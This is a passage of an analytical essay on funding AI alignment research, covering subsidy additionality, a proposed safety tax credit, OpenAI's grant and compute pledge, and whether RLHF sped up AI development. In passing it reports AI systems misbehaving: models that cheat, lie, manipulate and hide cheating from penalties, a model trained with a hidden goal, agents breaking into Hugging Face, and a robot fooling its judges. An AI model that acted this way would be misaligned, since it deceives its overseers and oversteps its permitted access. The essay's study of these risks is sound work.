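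Above all, the agents worked on problems where a score measured their progress, and nobody has a reliable score for whether a superintelligence is hiding its goals. If half of all alignment research is measurable and agents can do that half almost for free, people can spend all their time on the rest. That would double the number of people working on the hard problems, and the formula would give 1.41 times the progress on them. If 90 per cent of the research is measurable, the gain would be about 3.2 times. Theory might also suit agents, because a proof is easier to check than a model's honesty, and Resolution plans to automate much of its theoretical work for this reason.

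Agents can also speed up capability research, which would leave less time for alignment. If they made both kinds of research four times faster, dangerous AI would arrive in a quarter of the time, and alignment researchers would have made as much progress by then as they would have without agents. If capability research became four times faster and alignment research only twice as fast, alignment researchers would have made half as much progress. Chen and colleagues consider this gap a real risk. Serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test of a solution takes longer. Improvements in capability are usually easier to measure.

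Automation therefore increases what money can buy and makes the timing of a delay more important. A pause now would give researchers much better AI assistants than a pause in 2023 would have, but only if it left existing models and enough chips available for alignment work.

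## Whether subsidies pay for work developers would do anyway

A developer that wants to sell reliable products will pay for some alignment research itself. If a government or donor offers to pay instead, the developer can accept and move its own money elsewhere. If a company receives $100 million for alignment research and cuts its own alignment budget by $70 million, its accounts will show $100 million of subsidised research, but only $30 million of research is new. Additionality is 30 per cent, so each dollar of new research has cost the funder $3.33.

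The subsidy's effect also depends on what the company does with the $70 million it saved. It might lower its prices or pay its shareholders. But if it spends the money on capability research, the subsidy has produced more than twice as much new capability research as new alignment research.

### Research with and without a commercial return

How much a company cuts its own research spending depends on which research the subsidy covers. A hypothetical developer considers four projects and funds those that will earn it more than they cost.

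| Project | Cost | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a chatbot's mistakes | $40 million | $90 million |
| Blocking requests for harmful help | $30 million | $45 million |
| Testing for hidden goals | $20 million | $12 million |
| Studying small, deliberately misaligned models | $10 million | $2 million |

Without outside funding, the company would still spend $70 million on reducing mistakes and improving blocking. A donor who funds all four projects therefore pays $100 million for $30 million of new research, which they could get for $30 million by funding only the tests and the study of misaligned models.

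The tests and the study each cost $8 million more than they are worth to the company, so in principle a donor would only have to pay $16 million to get both done. But outsiders don't know what a project is worth to a company, and the company has a reason to understate it.

This is roughly why Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour alignment work that reduces accidents and misuse a lot relative to how much it improves the product. They expect companies to neglect such work because of competition, because its results are hard to measure, and because the public would share the harm from a catastrophe.

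Guest and colleagues' examples include making AI systems honest, stopping them from seeking power, and detecting when a system starts behaving in an unfamiliar way. Some of the paper's expert reviewers disagreed with the examples. Guest and colleagues would still fund some work that improves products, since a large funder may run out of better projects.

### What AI companies already research

Companies rarely reveal how much they spend on each kind of safety research, so outsiders have counted papers instead. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. The table shows the areas with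 the most papers, followed by three they expected to progress slowly without outside support.

| Area | Papers | Company's reasons to pay, or not to |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes products much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help meet rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
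| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Safety by design, such as systems with mathematical proofs of safety | 2 | A long-term bet that may produce less capable systems |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Could lead to regulation or lawsuits |
| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0 | Hard to blame any one company for a failure |

The four most popular areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have a fairly clear interest in most of them. This suggests that a general subsidy for alignment would pay for a lot of work that companies already want. But a paper count is a rough guide to effort, because companies keep some research secret, especially on robustness, where publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it. The count also missed some DeepMind work on how AI systems cooperate.

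Commercial interest doesn't fully explain what companies do, either. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its values and history. They left such values out of their predictions because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise. At least one of their predictions, that companies would have little reason to build model organisms, now looks doubtful. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it built one by training a model to have a hidden goal, then asked teams of researchers to find the goal. Interactions between AI systems have also become more pressing for companies since OpenAI's swarms of agents broke into Hugging Face. A research gap that a funder found in 2024 may therefore have closed.

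In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. After they divided the credit for joint papers, this research made up 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities'.

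The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only about 4 per cent of their papers covered risks such as misinformation, persuasion and medical or financial use. Six papers looked at behaviour such as flattery or persuasion, and none looked at addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a financial reason not to publicise problems with products they sell. The study's keyword search covered only titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some papers.

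Subsidies for studying released products might therefore mostly pay for research that wouldn't happen otherwise, but most of that research has little to do with preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone. A funder has to consider both how much new research it will get and how much that research would reduce the risk it cares about.

### How alignment support can backfire

Research can be entirely new and still make people less safe. Guest and colleagues describe four ways this could happen.

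- Capabilities may advance more than safety, for example if alignment makes a product more profitable and the company invests the profit in a more powerful one.
- Success with today's systems may give people a false sense of security about later ones.
- A system may become safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.
- Alignment helps whoever controls the system, including a dictator who wants to use it for mass surveillance.

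A method that only appears to work can create false security. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. They also suggest that Microsoft's release of its badly behaved Bing chatbot in 2023 may have been good for the world. Existing methods could probably have improved the chatbot, but they would also have hidden a warning, which is the danger Herd and cousin_it discussed.

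The gap between a developer's interests and society's has been called the "dangerous valley". Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and benefit society by $30 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, which is everything it has, and cost society $10 trillion. The developer gains on average from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 0.3 per cent. If alignment research reduces the chance from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the developer will release a system it would otherwise have withheld. Society then gains $30 billion but faces an expected loss of $500 billion.

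More research could bring the chance below 0.3 per cent, and a licensing regulator could block the release until then. Guest and colleagues think measures like these could reduce all four problems enough to make alignment support highly beneficial. The dangerous valley still gives funders a good reason to care about regulation, because the same research can help or harm depending on who decides when to release the system.

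Money intended for alignment can also fund other work. Guest and colleagues warn that researchers who want to build more capable AI may describe their work as alignment, especially if a programme is large and vague about what it funds. They are particularly concerned about loosely described plans for a "CERN for AI safety", one of the forms Fox suggested for his fund.

### A tax credit for safety research

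In *AI Security Tax Incentive* (March 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit meant to deal with some of these problems. A developer could claim 25 per cent of what it spends on qualifying research. To qualify, it would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years.

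In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the plan with a fictional developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income on which Matrix would pay no tax. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, this would save Matrix only $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of the $40 million. An ordinary tax credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill.

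It also matters whether the credit covers everything Matrix spends or only the increase. Haykel says the rule about the previous year's spending ensures that the credit rewards new investment, but he calculates the credit on the whole $40 million. If Matrix spent $39 million the year before, the government would give up $10 million in tax for a $1 million increase. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000.

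Even the increase might have happened without a credit, because AI companies have been growing so fast that many would raise their safety budgets anyway. If Matrix had already planned to go from $39 million to $40 million, the government would get no extra safety work for its money under either version.

Paying only for increases creates another problem, because spending more now can reduce later payments. When the US Congress introduced a general research credit in 1981, it paid companies 25 per cent of their spending above their average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned a company 25 cents, but it also raised the average for the next three years, which could cost the company the same 25 cents in later credits. The company gained mainly by getting the money sooner. Congress changed the formula in 1989. A credit on safety spending could have the same weakness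 if its baseline moved every year.

The hypothetical company with four projects shows how a credit can fail to prompt the most valuable research. A 25 per cent credit would reduce the cost of testing for hidden goals from $20 million to $15 million, but the tests are worth only $12 million to the company, so it wouldn't run them unless the credit were at least 40 per cent. If the 25 per cent credit covered all qualifying spending, the government would give up $17.5 million for work the company was already doing.

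Tax credits seem to increase ordinary research. The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence in 2000 and concluded that a dollar of tax credit led to about a dollar of additional research. But ordinary research usually has a commercial purpose, so a modest discount can make many projects worthwhile. Research that mainly prevents a catastrophe may need a much larger discount.

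Companies also respond to credits by relabelling other spending as research. In China, companies could get a large tax cut by spending more than a certain share of their revenue on research. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu estimated in 2021 that about 24 per cent of the research spending these companies reported was relabelled.

An AI developer could relabel a lot of its existing work as safety research. The proposal covers eight areas, including data privacy, protection against unauthorised access, and better ways for people to work with AI. Most large software companies already do such work. Suppose Matrix has 50 engineers who look after privacy and account security at a cost of $20 million a year. If it starts to count them as safety researchers, its qualifying spending rises from $40 million to $60 million without anyone changing jobs. The new total is well above the previous year's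 and adds $5 million to the credit.

The duty to publish is probably the plan's best protection against subsidising work developers would do anyway. A company would rather keep a commercially valuable method secret than share it with competitors for a 25 per cent discount. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the research was relevant to safety. But companies could withhold details for security reasons, and tax officials would struggle to tell whether those reasons were genuine. A narrower list of qualifying research would help more than the duty to publish.

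Axios reported that the group would ask Republicans to put the credit in that year's main budget bill, since they had almost no interest in regulating AI. The bill became law in July 2025 without the credit. The law did let companies deduct US research costs immediately instead of over five years, which makes both capability and alignment research cheaper.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

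Funders have also tried to influence a developer from inside. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant would provide $10 million a year in general support for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

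The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on whatever it liked. Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with Open Philanthropy, noted at the time that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. So nobody can say how much alignment research the grant bought. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than the money.

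Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, complained that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI cared less about the money than about the approval of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its advisers, both OpenAI researchers, lived with Karnofsky, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them.

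The grant may have mattered more than Hoffman thought. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the nonprofit later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations, and the grant made up more than a fifth of that. However, Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was far larger than the grant.

Critics now argue that Open Philanthropy helped a company that sped up AI development. Supporters reply that OpenAI existed before the grant and would have continued without it. If so, the money neither accelerated AI much nor paid for much new safety research, and the grant's value depends mainly on what the board seat achieved.

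The seat gave safety advocates influence for a while. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, Altman's allies now fill the board. It's hard to know what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky, because he might have influenced it in private conversations. But the $30 million did not buy lasting control over how OpenAI treated safety.

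### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it wanted to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It announced a new team and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was OpenAI's own commitment, not a subsidy, but it shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check how a developer uses resources meant for alignment.

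The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20 per cent applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total was growing quickly. If that total tripled every year and OpenAI spread the promised amount evenly over four years, the alignment work would get 5 per cent of the company's computing power in the first year but less than 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

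The team apparently got much less computing power than it expected. Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team never got close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One said OpenAI never explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little until the fourth year. Tech Brew reports that the *New Yorker* put the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

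The team published research on whether a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back more ambitious work. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, several more safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

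Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but said elsewhere that it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the move might be sensible but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasise testing real models more than theories about future ones.

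OpenAI could also point out that it promised the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute. The four years do not end until July 2027. But OpenAI has not published how much it has used, so this defence mostly shows how little the promise required. Most outsiders now treat the pledge as broken.

Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so alignment research as a whole lost less than OpenAI did. Similarly, if a grant lets one company hire alignment researchers away from another, the company's own team grows but the field may not.

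To avoid the vagueness of OpenAI's wording, an agreement to subsidise a developer should specify how much the developer will spend from its own budget, how many chips the researchers will get each month, and who may check the records. The funder can pay in instalments and stop paying if the company breaks the agreement. Even then, the company could cut safety work that the agreement doesn't cover.

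### Independent research groups

Funding a nonprofit such as Redwood Research usually has higher additionality, because the nonprofit has no large product budget to which it can divert the grant. Additionality isn't always 100 per cent, because another donor might have paid for the work or a developer might have hired the same people.

Outside researchers' main disadvantage is limited access. Strauss and colleagues note that only companies have full records of how people use their models, what goes wrong, and which data went into training. Outsiders usually have to work through a limited public interface. When a company gives academics internal access, it often requires them to get its approval before publishing.

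Better access can make research inside a company more useful per dollar, but that gain has to outweigh the loss from funding work the company would have paid for itself. Suppose 30 per cent of the work funded by a grant to a developer would not have happened without the grant, compared with 90 per cent for a grant to an independent group. The independent group is the better choice if its research is more than a third as useful per dollar as the developer's. But if the developer uses the grant only for projects it would otherwise have rejected, the group's research has to be more useful per dollar than the developer's. The choice of project may therefore matter more than who carries it out.

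Some projects also depend less on access than others. Researchers can build model organisms from small models that anyone can download, and mathematical work on safety by design may need no model. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models. Independent groups can do much of the work that companies have the least commercial reason to do. A funder still has to check who else is paying. A British government agency had already committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, one of the areas Delaney and colleagues found that companies neglect.

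Testing the newest models requires access to them, and companies already do a lot of this testing. Outside money can still be valuable, because a company has a reason to design tests that its own products will pass. If the company hires an outside tester, that doesn't fully solve the problem, since a tester that wants more business may go easy on it. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support safety evaluations however much companies spend on them. The subsidy might make test results much more trustworthy even if it adds few tests.

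Outside research can still displace company research. If a university publishes a good method for detecting hidden goals, a developer working on the same problem can cancel its own project and use the university's method. That is a good outcome if the method works, but the developer may again spend the savings on capabilities.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give verified academics samples of their data and to give accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements. Companies would need some legal protection, because the same records could help people sue them. A funder could do something similar on a smaller scale by requiring any developer that receives a grant to give independent researchers access. The researchers could easily check whether the developer had met this condition, unlike a promise to spend more on safety.

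## Whether alignment progress speeds up AI development

Alignment research can do harm if it brings dangerous AI closer, even if no company would have paid for that research. A finding that makes AI systems easier to control often makes them more useful too, and useful systems attract money to build more powerful ones. Critics usually cite RLHF as an example. People who feared advanced AI helped invent it, and it became a standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot.

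### How training on human feedback works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it a great deal, but not how to answer questions. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", the model might continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because the internet is full of quizzes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns this predictor into an assistant in three steps.

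1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
3. The model answers new requests, and the reward model scores each answer. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model usually relies on a simple formula. If it gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, then

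chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

The reward model makes mistakes, so reinforcement learning on its score alone might push the model being trained towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the version produced in the first step. The penalty doesn't help if people prefer a wrong answer because it sounds convincing.

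### From alignment research to a product

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people to judge its actions and train it to act in ways they would judge favourably. He expected the basic version to have problems, since people can't always evaluate the consequences of an action, and a system could behave well until it was powerful enough to act against them. He wanted to work on remedies, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so the remedies didn't interest them.

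Christiano considered starting with automatic feedback, but Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In their 2017 experiments, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing the better of two short clips about 900 times, without anyone having to define a backflip mathematically.

A larger team under Geoffrey Irving then applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Others at OpenAI began using the method in products. Long Ouyang and colleagues published the results in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT family of models. The largest was the same size as the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

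| InstructGPT model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
| 175 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time |
| 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | Raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time |

The small model had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3 and surely knew less, but raters preferred it because it did what they asked. This was a success for alignment in the everyday sense, and it was commercially valuable because a smaller model costs much less to run.

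### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which analysts at the bank UBS considered the fastest growth of any consumer internet app in 20 years.

A critic who commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was like an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF because it was almost the only difference he saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said RLHF made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google.

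Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and most people hadn't realised how good language models had become. They would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

The evidence on how much RLHF improved OpenAI's models is mixed. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had offered developers two versions of GPT-3.5. It trained the earlier one to imitate highly rated answers and the later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the later version was a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may also have changed the data, and another commenter who had tried the earlier version found ChatGPT obviously better at conversation.

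Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some users in February 2023. The critic considered it commercially unviable and believed, based on another researcher's guess, that Microsoft had released it without RLHF. This seemed to support his argument, but Microsoft kept the product going by limiting the length of conversations, which suggests that companies had cruder ways than RLHF to manage bad behaviour.

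The two disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic guessed that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that it would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Considering everything, he thought advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic replied that the extra money was probably three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

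Christiano's estimate of his own contribution was even smaller. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this was enough to put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten.

These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, including one who was judging his own career. But they narrowed their disagreement from whether RLHF was a disaster to a difference of a few weeks in how much it sped up AI development.

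### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano also argued that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. Another commenter objected that, if so, his work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most scientific work has its effect this way.

His answer also applies to the harm. If other researchers would have developed RLHF a year later, then developing it earlier gave alignment researchers an extra year to work on the problems it doesn't solve and companies an extra year to sell chatbots. This made AI safer overall only if the researchers' extra year reduced risk more than the companies' extra year increased it.

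He had another reason to doubt that holding back would help: if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated their models for longer, and investment would have risen faster once they realised what the models could do. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so time gained in 2020 was worth less than time gained later. He compared holding back with opposing improvements to the tax system to keep taxes painful, so that voters would reject new ones.

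One commenter asked why society couldn't use the warning to stop instead of rushing to catch up. The answer depends on whether governments can act by then. A quiet delay gives them no reason to prepare. A more useful AI system may alarm them into preparing, but it may also make them want one.

By 2026 Christiano was much more pessimistic about RLHF, which he had helped invent. In October he told reporters that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". In his Hinton Lectures in November, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to hide it better. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they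 could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

This position is compatible with his argument against holding back in 2023. Avoiding RLHF would have gained a few weeks in which nobody had a particular plan, whereas he wants a deliberate pause to be used for security and regulation. But his warnings weaken one part of his earlier case, the expectation that RLHF would lead to better methods. He now thinks it is unclear which of the alternatives will work, or when.

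### Safety tests that measure capability

RLHF raises the more general problem of distinguishing progress in safety from progress in AI as a whole. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models, combining each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. It then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on each safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing the safety of AI systems.

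They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The example below uses five invented models.

| Model | Capability | Test of common misconceptions | Test of resistance to tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 42 | 41 | 38 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 63 | 57 | 44 |
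| E | 78 | 72 | 61 |
| **Correlation with capability** | | **0.9** | **0.3** |

A company could raise its score on the misconceptions test just by building a more capable model. Advertising the higher score as progress in safety would be what the researchers call safetywashing.

Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used in training, including tests of truthfulness, knowledge of ethics, and how much people like a model's answers. The correlation was weaker for tests of social bias and of resistance to attackers who adapt their methods. More capable models did worse on some tests. For example, they were more likely to flatter users, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

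The researchers recommend defining safety research by goals that are measurably separate from general capability, which would help funders avoid paying for improvements that bigger models will bring anyway. But a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that work on truthfulness speeds up AI, since capable models may simply make fewer factual mistakes. Research with a low correlation isn't necessarily harmless either. Making a chatbot resist tricks may add nothing to its intelligence, but it may persuade a bank that was afraid of those tricks to buy it.

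Some alignment training makes models slightly worse at other things. In Chen and colleagues' test of automated researchers, for example, the small models lost some of their ability to follow detailed instructions. A developer might still earn more from a better-behaved model, so alignment research can speed up AI development through sales even when it slows technical progress.

### Nielsen's argument about the market

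In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. He worries less about an AI system escaping control than about the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give people and how much easier it would become to create dangerous technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

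Markets already provide some kinds of safety. Airlines lose customers when their planes crash, so they have a strong reason to prevent crashes. Customers also don't want AI systems that ignore instructions or embarrass them, and companies will work hard to fix those problems. The market does much less about harm to people who never bought the product. Nielsen thinks practical alignment work mostly fixes the problems customers care about, which makes AI acceptable to companies and armies and so helps fund systems with more dangerous abilities.

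Suppose an AI system does exactly what its users ask, and one in 10 million users wants to start a pandemic. If alignment makes the system popular enough to grow from 10 million users to 100 million, the number of people with expert help in starting a pandemic rises from one to ten.

Developers could try to align a system to refuse such requests. Some readers of Nielsen's essay have suggested aligning a superintelligence to a principle against developing even slightly dangerous technology. This might work for one system under one careful company, but a rival could leave the principle out, and a thief could train it away. Most customers also would not pay extra for a system that turned down profitable research because it was slightly dangerous.

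Nielsen may also shift attention too quickly from systems that escape control. AI systems that ran enough robots and infrastructure could deprive people of food and power without inventing anything. A funder who considers this the main danger has a stronger reason to support alignment research than Nielsen does.

### Risk compensation

Economists call a version of Nielsen's worry "risk compensation". Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year at its present level of use. Alignment research then halves the danger of each use, which would lower the chance to 0.5 per cent if use stayed the same. But customers trust the safer system more and use it 2.5 times as much, so the chance rises to about 1.25 per cent.

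0.5% × 2.5 = 1.25%

Each use is safer, but the total risk has risen by a quarter. If research halves the danger of each use, the total rises only if use more than doubles. If research removes 95 per cent of the danger, use would have to grow more than 20 times, so large improvements are much harder to cancel out than small ones.

Studies of road safety suggest that people often compensate less than this. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving less carefully, and that this had cancelled the benefit. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat belt laws found that wearing belts saved lives, and found no significant sign that it made drivers careless.

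When safety improves, AI companies might increase their risk-taking more than drivers do. A careless driver may die in the crash, while an AI company shares the harm of a catastrophe with everyone else and makes money from each additional use. But AI use has been growing quickly for many reasons, and only the growth that alignment causes should be counted as a response to better safety.

### Safety research in a race

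Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of AI, and his co-authors have modelled risk compensation among competing developers. In their model, each developer divides its resources between safety and performance. Better performance helps it win the race but makes its system more dangerous, while spending on safety makes the system less dangerous. An advance in safety research makes safety spending more effective, but the developer can respond by moving money from safety to performance.

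In a much simpler version, with invented numbers, a developer has $100 million to spend, and danger equals performance spending divided by effective safety spending. Research then makes safety spending twice as effective.

| | Spent on safety | Spent on performance | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | $40 million | $60 million | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |
| After it, same spending | $40 million | $60 million | 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 |
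| After it, some money moved | $25 million | $75 million | 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5 |
| After it, more money moved | $20 million | $80 million | 80 ÷ 40 = 2 |

The advance does harm only if the developer cuts its safety spending by more than three-eighths. A rival's progress might tempt it to cut that much, and if both developers make the same cut, neither gains a lead and both systems are more dangerous.

The result depends on how much developers care about avoiding a catastrophe. If they care a great deal, they will keep most of the extra safety. A regulator could also require the developer to keep spending $40 million on safety, in which case danger falls by half. The model also assumes that money saved on safety is useful for performance. This is realistic for chips, but less so for a mathematician who joined the company only to work on alignment.

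In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety work does harm on average if three assumptions are true. The assumptions are that AI systems will fail sooner or later, that a more powerful system will do more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. They compare this to a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Better equipment only makes the fall worse, because the climber gets higher first.

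For example, imagine that a system without safety work would soon fail and kill 1,000 people, while safety work would postpone the failure until a system could kill a billion. To reduce expected deaths, safety work would need a better than 99.9999 per cent chance of preventing the later failure.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think there are serious difficulties with the replies that failure may be avoidable and that safety measures could make failures less harmful. But their comparison with climbing overlooks that an AI company can recover from a small accident. A climber who dies in a fall from ten metres never reaches a hundred, whereas the company can repair its system and carry on, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Skipping safety work would then cause the small disaster without preventing the large one. The argument is much stronger if the small disaster would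 persuade governments to stop AI development, so it depends on how governments respond to warnings.

The argument also doesn't apply equally to all safety research. It fits well with work that hides failures until systems are powerful, but not with better ways to discover failures early, which let people see them while systems are weaker and the failures do less harm.

### How much acceleration cancels the benefit

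The time-and-researchers formula makes it possible to compare what alignment research adds with the time it might cost. If funding increases the number of researchers by 20 per cent, the square root of 1.2 gives 9.5 per cent more progress. Over five years, this gain disappears if dangerous AI arrives early by

60 months × (1 − 1/1.095) = 5.2 months

If AI development sped up by more than about five months, researchers would end up with less progress than they would have made without the funding. The next table shows the reverse calculation for a danger originally five years away.

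| Dangerous AI arrives earlier by | Extra researchers needed to make up for it |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.8% |
| 4 weeks | 3.1% |
| 10 weeks | 8.2% |
| 5.2 months | 20% |
| 1 year | 56% |

Christiano estimates that ChatGPT sped up AI development by at most four weeks, which would cancel the benefit of making the alignment field 3.1 per cent larger. That harm is small if RLHF attracted many people to alignment research or made their work much more productive, but it outweighs the benefit if RLHF did neither.

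Ordinary alignment research probably brings dangerous AI forward by far less time than this. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 20,000 on capabilities, and each alignment researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does. Adding 200 alignment researchers would then be equivalent to adding 20 capability researchers, or 0.1 per cent. Under the same square-root relationship, capabilities would progress 0.05 per cent faster, and dangerous AI would arrive about a day earlier. Even if every new alignment researcher contributed as much to capabilities as a full-time capability researcher, it would arrive only about nine days earlier.

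The worry that alignment progress speeds up AI development applies mainly to rare results like RLHF that change what companies can sell. A funder can't know which project will produce one, but can at least ask whether a company would be eager to use the result.

Each lost week matters more the closer dangerous AI is. Christiano told Patel that on the current path there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. With a year left, speeding up AI by one month cancels the benefit of 20 per cent more researchers, and speeding it up by four weeks takes 17 per cent more researchers to offset.

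### Companies that people founded because of safety

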